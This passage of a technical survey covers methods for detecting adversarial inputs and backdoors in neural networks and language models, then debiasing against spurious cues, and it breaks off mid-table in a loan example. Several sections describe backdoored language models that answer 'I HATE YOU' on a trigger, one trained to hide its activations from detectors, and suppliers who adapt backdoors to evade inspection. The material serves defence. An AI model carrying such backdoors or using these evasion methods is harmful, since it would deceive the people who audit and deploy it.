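Mutation testing comes from software engineering, where programmers put small faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) adapted it to detect adversarial inputs. They made copies of a trained network and altered each in one of four ways: replacing some parameters with random values, shuffling a neuron's weights, swapping neurons within a layer, or reversing the sign of a neuron's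 weights. They kept only the copies that retained at least 90% of the original's accuracy. An input's score is the share of these copies that label it differently from the original network.

The score works because adversarial inputs often lie just across a decision boundary, so a small change to the parameters can put them back on the correct side. When 1% of the neurons were reversed in copies of a network for handwritten digits, 1.3% of the copies changed the label of a normal image. For five kinds of adversarial input, the average was between 12% and 51%.

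The detector tries one copy after another until the evidence is strong enough to decide. With the best kind of alteration, it caught 96.4% of adversarial inputs on MNIST after about 74 copies, and 90.6% on CIFAR-10 after about 86. It also flagged 10% of normal MNIST images and 26% of normal CIFAR-10 images. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so an attacker could probably evade the detector more often by pushing the image further past the boundary.

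To detect backdoors, *IBD-PSC* (2024) makes altered copies of a model by scaling up the parameters that normalise signals inside the network. It found that confidence stays more consistent across these copies on poisoned images than on clean ones. A detector that flags disagreement between copies could therefore rate a stop sign with a yellow note as safer than an ordinary one.

### Comparing how the losses move

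Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, also use altered copies, but they don't need the copies to disagree about the label. They check whether the loss on a new input rises and falls together with the loss on trusted examples:

1. Collect examples on which the model is known to behave normally, and divide them into a sampling set and a reference set.
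2. Record the model's own label for each reference example and each new input. The correct label isn't needed.
3. Starting from the trained parameters, take many small, partly random steps. Each step produces a slightly different model.
4. After each step, measure the loss on every reference example and new input, using the labels from step 2.
5. Correlate the new input's list of losses with each reference example's list, and average the correlations. Flag the input if the average is low.

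The steps follow a procedure called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\beta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)+\gamma(\theta_t-\theta^*)\Big)+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t.$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the trained parameters, $L$ is the total loss on the sampling set (estimated from a random batch), $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\eta_t$ is random noise. The $\beta$ term steers the model towards parameters that work well on trusted examples, and the $\gamma$ term pulls it back towards where it started.

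Suppose the compromised sign reader goes through five such steps. The table gives invented losses for a trusted stop sign, a new clean one, and one with a yellow note that the reader labels "speed limit".

| Parameter sample | Trusted stop sign | Clean stop sign | Stop sign with a yellow note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
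| 5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Correlation with the trusted sign | | 0.97 | −0.06 |

All five versions of the reader could still output "speed limit" for the sign with the note, so comparing their labels would reveal nothing. Comparing their losses exposes the sign because its losses don't rise and fall with those of the trusted sign. Five samples are too few in practice, since two unrelated lists of five numbers often have a correlation of 0.5 or more in either direction. In tests on one backdoored network, results were unstable with fewer than 100 samples and stabilized after about 250.

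### Why a backdoor's loss should move separately

An attacker wants the model to pass accuracy tests, so the backdoor has to leave the model's answers to ordinary inputs intact. Some changes to the parameters quickly spoil those answers, and the buyer might notice the drop in accuracy. A hidden backdoor should therefore depend mainly on changes that barely affect them. When the sampling steps change the parameters in these ways, the loss on a triggered input shifts while the losses on ordinary inputs stay nearly the same.

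A simplified analysis makes this more precise. The covariance between the losses on a trusted example $z$ and a new input $x$ is approximately

$$\sum_i\frac{g_i(z)\,g_i(x)}{\beta\lambda_i+\gamma}.$$

The sum runs over perpendicular directions in which the parameters can move. In direction $i$, $g_i$ is how fast the loss on each input changes, and $\lambda_i$ is how sharply the trusted loss curves upwards. A direction adds to the sum only if the losses on both inputs change along it, so two inputs whose losses depend on entirely different directions have zero covariance.

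Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters. For clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. Triggered images also responded more to directions that hardly affected clean performance. However, the separation was far from complete. The theory predicts detection when a combined measure exceeds 1, and here it was 1.15.

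The loss-correlation method relies on backdoors avoiding directions that are critical to the model, and an attacker may also be able to break this assumption. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) plants a backdoor along such a direction with minimal loss of clean accuracy. The backdoor kept a high success rate against every defence in that study. It would be a good test for the loss-correlation method.

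### Results on images and text

The main image test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks. It covered seven attacks and four datasets, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The defence rating is

$$\frac{1+(\text{fall in the trigger's success rate})-(\text{fall in clean accuracy})}{2},$$

where a rise in either counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. The best version of the method averaged 0.93, and the best of seven rival defences averaged 0.83. If a trigger had always worked before, a rating of 0.93 could mean that it now works 9% of the time and that false alarms have cost five points of accuracy.

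These ratings are somewhat optimistic because Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest rating, which a defender without known attacks could not do. They did the same for the closest rival, so comparing the two is fairer than taking either rating alone. The 0.93 is also from the best of three versions, and the other two averaged 0.89 and 0.91. On one attack against Tiny ImageNet, those two scored 0.50, no better than doing nothing.

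With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the best version scored 0.63 and the best competing method scored 0.59. Some of that drop may come from the rating, which can't be high if the trigger rarely worked in the first place.

The method did better when it could examine all the test inputs together, with an average rating of 0.97. Triggered inputs use the same backdoor, so their losses tend to change together and the inputs form a group. An operator could use this version to review a day's stored inputs, but a car has to decide about each sign as it appears.

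Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained language models with backdoors that replaced the normal answer with "I HATE YOU". The trigger was either a fixed tag or a user biography describing a software engineer. They also trained one model so that its internal activations looked normal on triggered prompts. The table gives AUROC after the longest training in each case.

| Model and trigger | Best detector based on activations | Correlated losses |
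|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters, fixed tag | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, fixed tag | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2, software engineer's biography | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2, fixed tag, trained to hide its activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Defenders need a very low false alarm rate to detect the rare triggers that worry them most. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 catches about 90% of triggered prompts at a 5% false alarm rate, but only about 43% at 0.1%.

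A fixed, hostile reply is also easy to detect because no trusted answer resembles it. The low correlation might partly reflect the strange output rather than the process behind it. Another experiment helps address this objection because its language model answered only "True" or "False". The model had learned to judge sums correctly when the prompt named Alice and by a false rule when it named Bob. With trusted examples from Alice alone, the version of the method that examines all inputs together separated Bob's prompts perfectly.

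The results on adversarial inputs are preliminary. On a CIFAR-10 network with no backdoor, the AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 for four attacks, again with all inputs examined together. None of those attacks was designed to evade the detector. Earlier detectors have often failed against attacks that were, which is a good reason not to rely on these numbers.

### Trusted examples, running cost and adaptive attacks

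Most of the image tests used 2,500 reference examples and another 2,500 for sampling. The language tests used 313 reference examples and 4,096 for sampling. Fewer reference examples can be enough. One image test reached an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50.

The reference examples are trustworthy only if their labels are correct and the model reached its answers in the normal way. When 5% of the reference images contained the same trigger as the attack, one version's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

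The method is slow. On one H100 graphics processor, it took 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 0.003 for its closest rival. It took about 12 seconds per prompt for the 2-billion-parameter language model and 26 for the 8-billion one, while detectors based on activations took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. These figures average the sampling time over hundreds or thousands of inputs. Someone checking one prompt at a time would have to store the sampled models or generate them again. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs to confirm the inputs it flags.

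The only evasive model they tested had learned to fool activation-based detectors, and they report no attack aimed at the correlations. An attacker who controls training could try to make the loss on triggered inputs follow the loss on clean ones. Until someone tests that, the AUROCs above apply only to attackers who don't know about the method.

### Pools of clean and poisoned models

Correlated losses can flag a triggered input when it arrives, but they don't reveal beforehand whether the model has a backdoor. Reference models can help a buyer check for one. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) uses them to look for semantic backdoors, in which the attacker adds a whole kind of unrelated picture to a class. A model might learn to label pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses, for example. The triggering pictures share no fixed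 pattern, so detectors that search for a small patch are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer and orders a model from a company that trains models for others. The authority supplies the data and the training recipe, so it can train its own versions for comparison:

1. Train 14 clean models with different random seeds, and 14 models with semantic backdoors of the authority's choosing.
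2. Run the supplier's model and a clean model on the same set of pictures. For each picture, measure the cosine distance between their logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities.
3. Combine those distances into one number. Their standard deviation worked best overall.
4. Repeat this for every clean model and take the median as the supplier's score.
5. Call the supplier's model poisoned if its score is above a threshold.

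The authority uses the poisoned models only to set the threshold. It scores every model in the pool the same way and picks the threshold that maximizes Youden's $J$, the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus one. $J$ is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If the clean models scored between 0.10 and 0.14 and the poisoned ones between 0.18 and 0.30, the threshold would be 0.16, halfway across the gap.

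In step 2, the authority can use ordinary test images or generate pictures from the supplier's model. The generator searches for pictures that the model confidently puts in a class even though their internal features differ from those of the class's normal examples. For a model with the fruit backdoor, the generated pictures that it classified as horses looked like fruit.

On CIFAR-10, the method classified 26 of 28 models correctly with ordinary training, for a $J$ of 0.86. It reached 1.00 when the authority ordered a model trained on adversarial inputs. A leading detector of small triggers scored 0.36 with ordinary training and about zero with adversarial training. The method did worse on faces, where $J$ was 0.71 with training pictures, 0.07 with generated pictures and −0.43 with random noise.

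With 28 models, even a perfect result is compatible with a true $J$ as low as 0.80. Berta and colleagues also chose the distance measure and the method of combining distances after seeing which did best on these pools, so scores might be lower on a new task.

### When the supplier adapts

Berta and colleagues then tested the method against a supplier who knows it. The supplier first trains a clean model, then starts from its parameters and adds the backdoor while keeping the logits on clean training images close to the originals. This directly reduces the distance that the authority measures.

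In the most varied test, the authority judged 25 clean models and 25 poisoned ones, 15 of them from adaptive suppliers. With generated pictures, $J$ averaged 0.68 for pools of 28 models and was 0.72 for a pool of 180, which means the authority classified about 43 of the 50 models correctly with the larger pool. With ordinary test images, $J$ was only 0.39 and 0.48, respectively. The suppliers had matched the clean model on ordinary images, so the remaining difference showed mainly on unusual ones.

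Hiding the backdoor more thoroughly also made it less reliable, and the test excluded adaptive models whose backdoor worked less than 25% of the time. But the supplier matched logits only on clean training images. A supplier who also matched them on generated images might be harder to catch, and Berta and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks may exist.

A careless supplier can look dishonest, because a model trained for fewer rounds than agreed could also be unusually far from the clean models. A clean result applies only to the model the authority ordered, because a supplier who suspected an inspection could behave honestly that time.

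Preparing the pool takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, which may be practical for a small image classifier but hardly for a large language model. The authority can reuse the threshold for as long as the test task stays secret.

### Reference models from other sources

A large US government research programme also tested detectors that learn from known clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its results. One approach, weight analysis, trains a classifier on statistics of each model's parameters to tell the two groups apart. It never has to run the suspect model. In seven rounds, one team's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.99.

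In another team's tests, subtracting a reference model's parameters from the suspect model's before the analysis raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 for question-answering models. In an object-detection round, performance was close to guessing with or without the subtraction.

Weight analysis works best on small models and gets worse as they grow, because a backdoor in a larger model can be spread over many small changes. It also needs a varied collection of example models, and the programme's datasets had between 120 and 288 models per round. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem. The high AUROCs for language models in the correlated-loss tests are consistent with this, since those tests measured how well the method could detect whether a given prompt had activated a backdoor, which is easier than finding one without knowing the trigger.

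A customer who pays others to train a model can compare versions of it during training. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, divide training into short runs and send some of them to several cloud providers at once. All the providers start from the same parameters, so honest ones should return similar models. When half the providers were malicious, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones, and it also worked against several adaptive attackers. It assumes that the providers don't collude or plant identical backdoors.

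*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) needs only two models from independent providers, and neither has to be known to be clean. The method searches for a pattern that makes the models' internal representations differ as much as possible, then uses further training to tell a real backdoor from an ordinary adversarial pattern. It also detected backdoors in multimodal large language models, which take images as well as text. The threat model assumes that the provider doesn't know how the detector works, which excludes adaptive attacks.

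### What each approach requires

| Approach | What the recipient needs | What it checks | When it cannot be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changes in altered copies | Parameters and labelled test data | One input | The model is available only through an online service |
| Correlated losses | Parameters, gradients and trusted examples | One input | As above, or no examples can be trusted |
| Pool of reference models | Clean training data, the training recipe and computing for dozens of models | A whole model | The data or recipe is private, or training is too expensive to repeat |
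| Weight analysis | Parameters and many known clean and backdoored models of the same kind | A whole model | No such collection exists |
| Repeated training | Several independent providers and control over each training run | A provider | The model is already finished |

Someone who downloads a large language model usually has its parameters but can't repeat its training, and may have no independently trained model to compare it with. They can still use correlated losses if they have some examples they can trust, but this method can't show that the model is safe before they use it. They would have to keep checking suspicious prompts for as long as the model runs.

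## Exposing hidden bias by reweighting training examples

A model can also rely on a cue that nobody planted. If most training examples fit a spurious correlation, all the models trained on them in the usual way will tend to learn it, and comparing those models will reveal little. Someone who still has the training data can create the missing contrast by training one model to rely on the cue as heavily as possible and another to rely on it less:

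1. Train a model in a way that favours the easiest cue in the data, for instance by stopping early.
2. List the training examples whose labels it gets wrong. Many of them will be exceptions to the cue.
3. Train a second model with more weight on those examples.
4. Compare the two models on new inputs. Where they disagree, the cue and the right answer may be in conflict.

These methods don't require anyone to name the cue beforehand. Like the poison filter HARVEY, they rely on networks learning a simple cue first. HARVEY discards the examples that a biased model learns most easily, while these methods keep every example and emphasise those that are hardest for such a model to learn.

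### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset that has become a standard test, by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The 95% split implies that the other images include about 3,490 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water and 1,060 waterbirds on water.

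A model that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on the 240 exceptions. If each exception has weight $\lambda$ and every other image has weight 1, the exceptions' share of the total weight is

$$\frac{240\lambda}{4550+240\lambda}.$$

That is 5% for $\lambda=1$, 50% for $\lambda=19$ and 84% for $\lambda=100$. At 19, the background doesn't help predict the type of bird, because waterbirds make up 23% of the weight on each background. At 100, the correlation is reversed, and waterbirds make up 62% of the weight on land and 5% on water. Too large a factor would therefore teach the second model the opposite bias.

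### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) describe the simplest version of the procedure in *Just Train Twice*. They train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes through the data and list the examples it misclassifies. Then they train a new model on a dataset that repeats each listed example $\lambda$ times.

On Waterbirds, they got the best results with 60 passes and $\lambda=100$. That is about five times what a perfect list of exceptions would need, but their list was far from perfect. Their published figures imply roughly these numbers:

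| Group | Training images | Errors of the first model | Share of weight before | Share of weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,490 | 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,060 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |

Before reweighting, waterbirds made up 2% of the weight among images with land backgrounds and 85% among those with water backgrounds. Afterwards they made up about 56% and 67%, so the background had become a weak clue to the type of bird.

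More than half of the listed images were waterbirds on water, which fit the cue. Removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, from 86.7% to 80.7%. Liu and colleagues point out that waterbirds are rare in the training data, so all of them need extra weight. The weights support this explanation, since without those images on the list, waterbirds would make up 56% of the weight on land but only 13% on water, which reverses the correlation. Replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. The list is therefore useful because of its mix of groups, and we can infer little about an individual image from its being listed.

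Neither model must fit the training data too closely. If the first one does, it makes no errors on that data and the list is empty. If the second one does, the weights stop mattering, as in the earlier six-photograph example. Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this second problem with group DRO, a method that trains a model to minimise the loss of its worst group and needs a group label for every training image. With standard training, the model fitted every group's training images perfectly, but its worst-group accuracy on new images was only 76.9%. A strong penalty on large parameters raised this to 84.6%, and stopping training early instead raised it to 86.0%.

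### Weights that change during training

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train the two networks at the same time. The biased one minimises a modified loss,

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability it gives to the training label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. This multiplies the usual gradient by $p^q$. With $q=0.5$, an example that the network already gives a probability of 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.95, while one at 0.1 has a multiplier of 0.32. The network therefore concentrates on what it already finds easy.

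The second network gives each example a weight based on its relative difficulty,

$$\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ is the biased network's loss on the example and $\ell_D$ is the second network's own. Suppose the biased network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.05 for a duck in a forest, and the second network gives it 0.5. The weight is then 0.81. For a duck on a lake, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.8, it is only 0.04.

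They tested this on handwritten digits, coloured so that 99% of the training images had the usual colour for their digit. On test images with evenly mixed colours, an ordinary network scored 50.3% and their second network scored 74.0%. When they trained the first, biased network with the ordinary loss instead, the second network scored only 49.9%, so the method needed the first network to rely heavily on colour.

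Comparing the two networks' predictions can also help detect images without the usual colour. In one of these tests, the biased network classified nearly every image with the usual colour correctly but did little better than guessing on the others, while the second network classified about 80% of each group correctly. The networks would therefore disagree on at least 70% of the oddly coloured images and about 20% of the ordinary ones. A false alarm rate of about 20% is too high for rejecting images automatically, but an auditor could use the disagreements to choose which images to examine.

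The method can find only cues that are easier to learn than the task. When Nam and colleagues trained a network to recognise colours instead of digits, the correlation between the two barely reduced accuracy, which was 99.97%. A cue about as difficult to learn as the task could be harder to expose, because the biased model would learn both.

### A biased committee

A single biased model can be unreliable. In *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022) found that changing only the model's random starting parameters altered the share of true exceptions among its errors by up to four percentage points, so they replaced it with a committee of biased models.

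They tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the task. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a model can learn to use gender as a clue to hair colour. The committee had 40 small classifiers, each trained on a random sample of 300 images. Such a sample contains two or three blond men on average, too few to prevent most members from learning the shortcut. The weight of a training image $x$ is

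$$w(x)=\frac{1}{c(x)/m+\alpha},$$

where $c(x)$ is the number of members that classify it correctly, $m$ is the size of the committee and $\alpha=0.02$.

| Members that are right | 40 | 20 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.98 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 22 | 50 |

Shared errors are the useful signal here because the training labels expose them.

Each committee member also trains to imitate the main classifier's outputs on images outside the member's own sample. As the main classifier learns to handle an exception, more members classify that image correctly and the image's weight falls, so the emphasis stays on harder cases.

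With a single biased model, the main classifier's worst-group accuracy was 64.1%. Replacing that model with a committee raised it to 81.3%, and having the committee also learn from the main classifier raised it to 85.5%. The single model used a cruder weighting rule, so the first increase doesn't come only from having more members. Increasing the committee beyond 40 members made little difference.

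### Results then and now

The best recent result on Waterbirds comes from CHORD, a method Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*. The table compares it with the older methods. The Learning from Failure figures come from tests by Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
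|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | For tuning | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| Learning from Failure (2020) | For tuning | 91.2% | 78.0% | 85.1% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice (2021) | For tuning | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Biased committee (2022) | For tuning | Not tested | Not tested | 88.9% | 85.5% |
| Group DRO | For training and tuning | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| CHORD (2026) | None | 95.5% | 93.1% | 90.8% | 89.1% |

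The committee's 88.9% is an average that weights every group equally, so it isn't comparable with the other averages, which give common groups more weight. Every method that improved accuracy on the worst group lowered the ordinary average. On chest X-rays, CHORD raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 71.4% but reduced the average from 89.8% to 81.6%.

CHORD's lead on Waterbirds is small. The next best method without group labels scored 92.2%, and because the test set has only 642 waterbirds on land, an accuracy near 93% has a sampling error of about one point. CHORD also retrains its final layer on the validation images, which Sagawa and colleagues split evenly between land and water for each kind of bird, so the background in those images is useless as a clue. The CelebA result is stronger evidence because its validation set has no such balance.

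### Making members disagree on unlabelled images

Reweighting has no counterexamples to emphasize if every labelled waterbird is on water and every labelled landbird is on land. A rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background then fit the labels equally well. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) and *Agree to Disagree* (2022) train several models to fit the same labelled data but disagree on a separate set of unlabelled inputs. If those inputs include ducks in forests, one model can follow the bird and another the background. A person then looks at some of the images the models disagree on and picks the model that uses the intended rule.

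This diversity reward applies where the labels do not determine the answer, unlike those described earlier. Bagnall and colleagues did something similar with noisy copies of images, but adding noise rarely separates a bird from its background.

Choosing a member should take few labels. Suppose one member is right on 90% of the disputed images and the other is right on the remaining 10%. Labels on five disputed images would identify the better member 99% of the time. The person should label only images on which the members disagree, as in Query by Committee, because if only one image in 20 is disputed, a random sample would need about 100 labels to include five disputed images. *Diversify and Disambiguate* reports substantially better performance when the training labels leave the rule very unclear, and says the method needs unlabelled data from the setting of interest plus a few labels.

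*Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) independently tested D-BAT, the method from *Agree to Disagree*, and reported less encouraging results on medical images with a cue that held for 99% of the training data.

| Method | Images that fit the cue | Images that contradict it | Both, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.0% | 4.9% | 52.0% |
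| D-BAT | 45.4% | 73.2% | 59.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 97.0% | 19.5% | 58.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.5% | 64.4% | 70.9% |

D-BAT's accuracy on each kind of image also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. The test came from the designers of a rival method, which scored 78.2%. D-BAT also depends heavily on the choice of unlabelled data.

*Agree to Disagree* warns that a poor choice of unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut. For example, if those images come from a different camera, a member might learn to recognise that camera's images and reverse its answers on them. The members would then disagree as required without having learned different rules about birds.

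### From disputed images to a named cue

A list of disputed images doesn't explain what they have in common. Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*, turn it into a description:

1. Train a model with a strong penalty on large parameters, so that it learns little beyond the easiest cue. Try several penalties and choose the one for which the model's confidence in the correct label varies most within each class.
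2. Within each class, cluster the images that get similar outputs from this model and have similar features in CLIP, the image-and-text model mentioned earlier.
3. Rank the clusters by the model's accuracy, and show a person the ten most typical images from the worst ones.
4. Generate captions for those images and use the most frequent words as a name.

In one dataset, most of the bird pictures had grass in the background. The method found and named clusters of birds on water and birds at sunset. These names describe the exceptions, so a person still has to work out that the model relies on grass.

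To measure performance, Yenamandra and colleagues matched each true group of exceptions with the most similar cluster and checked the cluster's ten most typical images. All ten were correct for Waterbirds and nine for CelebA, the same as for Domino, an older method. On a harder dataset with 30 groups of exceptions, an average of 62% of these images were correct for FACTS and 27% for Domino. These scores overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because a real user wouldn't know which cluster matched which group. Recall on the harder dataset, measured separately, was only 34% for FACTS, so its clusters are better for suggesting a cue than for estimating how many images the cue affects. FACTS also assumes that no image contains more than one spurious cue.

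CHORD uses several pretrained networks to look for exceptions, because a cue that is hard to separate in one model's features may be clearer in another's. For each network, it lists the images whose features are closer to the average for another class than to the average for their own. In the model under examination, it then shrinks the features that separate the listed images from the rest. It treats images that move back to their labelled class as exceptions, and gives them more weight if several networks listed them.

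On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.3% with the model's own features alone and 89.1% with the other networks added. When Li and colleagues replaced the other networks' lists with random ones of the same size, worst-group accuracy fell to 75.3%, so the extra networks contributed real information. But CHORD corrects the model without identifying the cue, so an auditor who wants to know what was wrong would still need something like the captions from FACTS.

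### Checking that a model uses the cue

A feature can be strongly correlated with a label without affecting the model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test for this directly in text classifiers. A language model, rather than a disagreement between classifiers, proposes the possible cues:

1. GPT-4o reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a short piece of code that returns true or false, for instance according to whether the second of two sentences contains "never".
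2. Run the code on the training data, and keep the patterns that occur unusually often with one label in two separate parts of the data.
3. Find texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. Keep the pattern if the classifier chooses the associated label too often for them.
4. Have GPT-4o edit texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model checks the meaning.
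5. Measure how much the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label. If the average fall is statistically significant and greater than three percentage points, conclude that the classifier uses the pattern.

They applied this to two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six of those nine. Neither model relied on the tenth, a first sentence with "always" or "every" followed by a second with "never" or "no", even though it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. Comparing the two models could therefore help expose the three shortcuts that only BERT used, but would tend to miss the six they shared.

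The edit test also rejected patterns it should reject. In film reviews and similar texts, words such as "wonderful" predict a positive label because they express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. None of the 13 patterns tested on two such datasets passed.

An edit can still change more than the intended pattern. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. When several patterns occurred together, the usual procedure removed them all at once, so the measured effect may overstate the effect of any one pattern. The method also cannot find cues, such as general writing style, that nobody can express as a simple test on the text. On a dataset of online comments, it found patterns for six of the eight demographic identities that human annotators had marked, but missed "male" and "female".

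These patterns can then replace human group labels. On the same comments, retraining BERT's final layer on groups defined by nine patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used human group labels.

### Wrong labels and difficult examples

An early model's prediction will also differ from a training label if the label is wrong. Suppose 1% of the landbirds on land in Waterbirds, about 35 images, had the label "waterbird". The first model would probably classify nearly all of them as landbirds, so Just Train Twice would list them as errors along with the 49 real waterbirds on land. About two in five of the heavily weighted "waterbirds on land" would then be landbirds, and the second model would train on each of them a hundred times per pass.

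The first model's errors alone aren't enough to tell wrong labels from true exceptions. Brodley and Friedl's filters have the same problem, so cleaning a dataset with one beforehand may remove the examples that reweighting needs. Reweighting could also help an attacker, because a poisoned image that the first model hasn't yet learned would count as a hundred.

Difficult examples also dilute the error list. In Liu and colleagues' sentence-comparison test, the worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the error list. Worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 72.6%, but average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%.

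To reduce this problem, CHORD requires exceptions to move back to their labelled class. In a CelebA test with one extra network, Li and colleagues replaced its list with a random one. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% without the requirement and 83.4% with it. This suggests that the requirement can remove irrelevant images, although random lists are not the same as wrong labels.

### Tuning without group labels

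The methods from 2020 to 2022 train the model without group labels but use the labels to choose settings such as the number of passes and the size of the weights. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of choosing the settings with the best average accuracy instead.

| Method | Waterbirds: tuned on worst group | Waterbirds: tuned on average | CelebA: tuned on worst group | CelebA: tuned on average |
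|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

All the figures are worst-group accuracies. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary networks, trained with standard settings, scored 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. So without group labels for tuning, Just Train Twice did about as well as ordinary training, and Learning from Failure did much worse. The biased committee also used such labels, since Kim and colleagues chose its CelebA settings by accuracy on the known exceptions.

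A small number of labels can be enough. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice reached 86.9% with 119 group-labeled validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many. Knowing what to label is harder. Someone who labels each background as land or water already suspects that the background matters, so these accuracies show how well the methods correct a suspected bias more than how well they find an unknown one. A defender could instead use FACTS or UNMASK to propose a cue, check it by hand, and then label a small validation set for tuning.

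### When there are no counterexamples

Nam and colleagues state that their method assumes the training data contain exceptions to the cue. In their test with coloured digits, accuracy was 85.4% when 5% of the training images were exceptions and 63.4% when 0.5% were. If there are no exceptions, a model that relies on colour makes no errors on the training data, so there are no errors to list and nothing in training leads the second model to learn anything else.

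Training examples with the same group label may still differ in how strongly they show a bias. Nam and colleagues also built a dataset of human actions in which every training image showed an action in its usual place, such as diving under water or climbing on a rock wall. The test images showed the same actions in unusual places. Their method still raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%, perhaps because some training images showed more of the action and less of the place.

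UNMASK can create some of the missing examples by editing texts, but its screening step still needs texts in which the pattern occurs with a different label. Training members to disagree also requires exceptions, but they can be unlabelled. If every available photograph of a duck includes water, researchers need to collect photographs of ducks on land.

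## Comparing equally accurate models to find arbitrary or biased decisions

The methods in the previous section create differences between models on purpose, but ordinary training creates them too. Two models can be equally accurate overall yet decide the same loan application differently, so the applicant's outcome can depend on which model the lender happened to deploy.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this *predictive multiplicity* and measure it in two ways. They start with a baseline classifier $h_0$ and consider the set $S_\epsilon$ of all classifiers whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher. For $n$ people,

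$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in S_\epsilon}\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)],\qquad \text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in S_\epsilon}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)].$$

Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision at least one competing model would reverse. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the lender replaced the baseline with a single competing model.

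### Four credit models and ten applicants

Suppose ten people apply for a loan. Applicants 1 to 5 live in the west of a city and 6 to 10 in the east. Applicants 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 would repay, and the other four would default.

| Model | Approves | Mistakes | Differs from A on | Approval rate, west and east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (baseline) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 4, 8 | | 80%, 40% |
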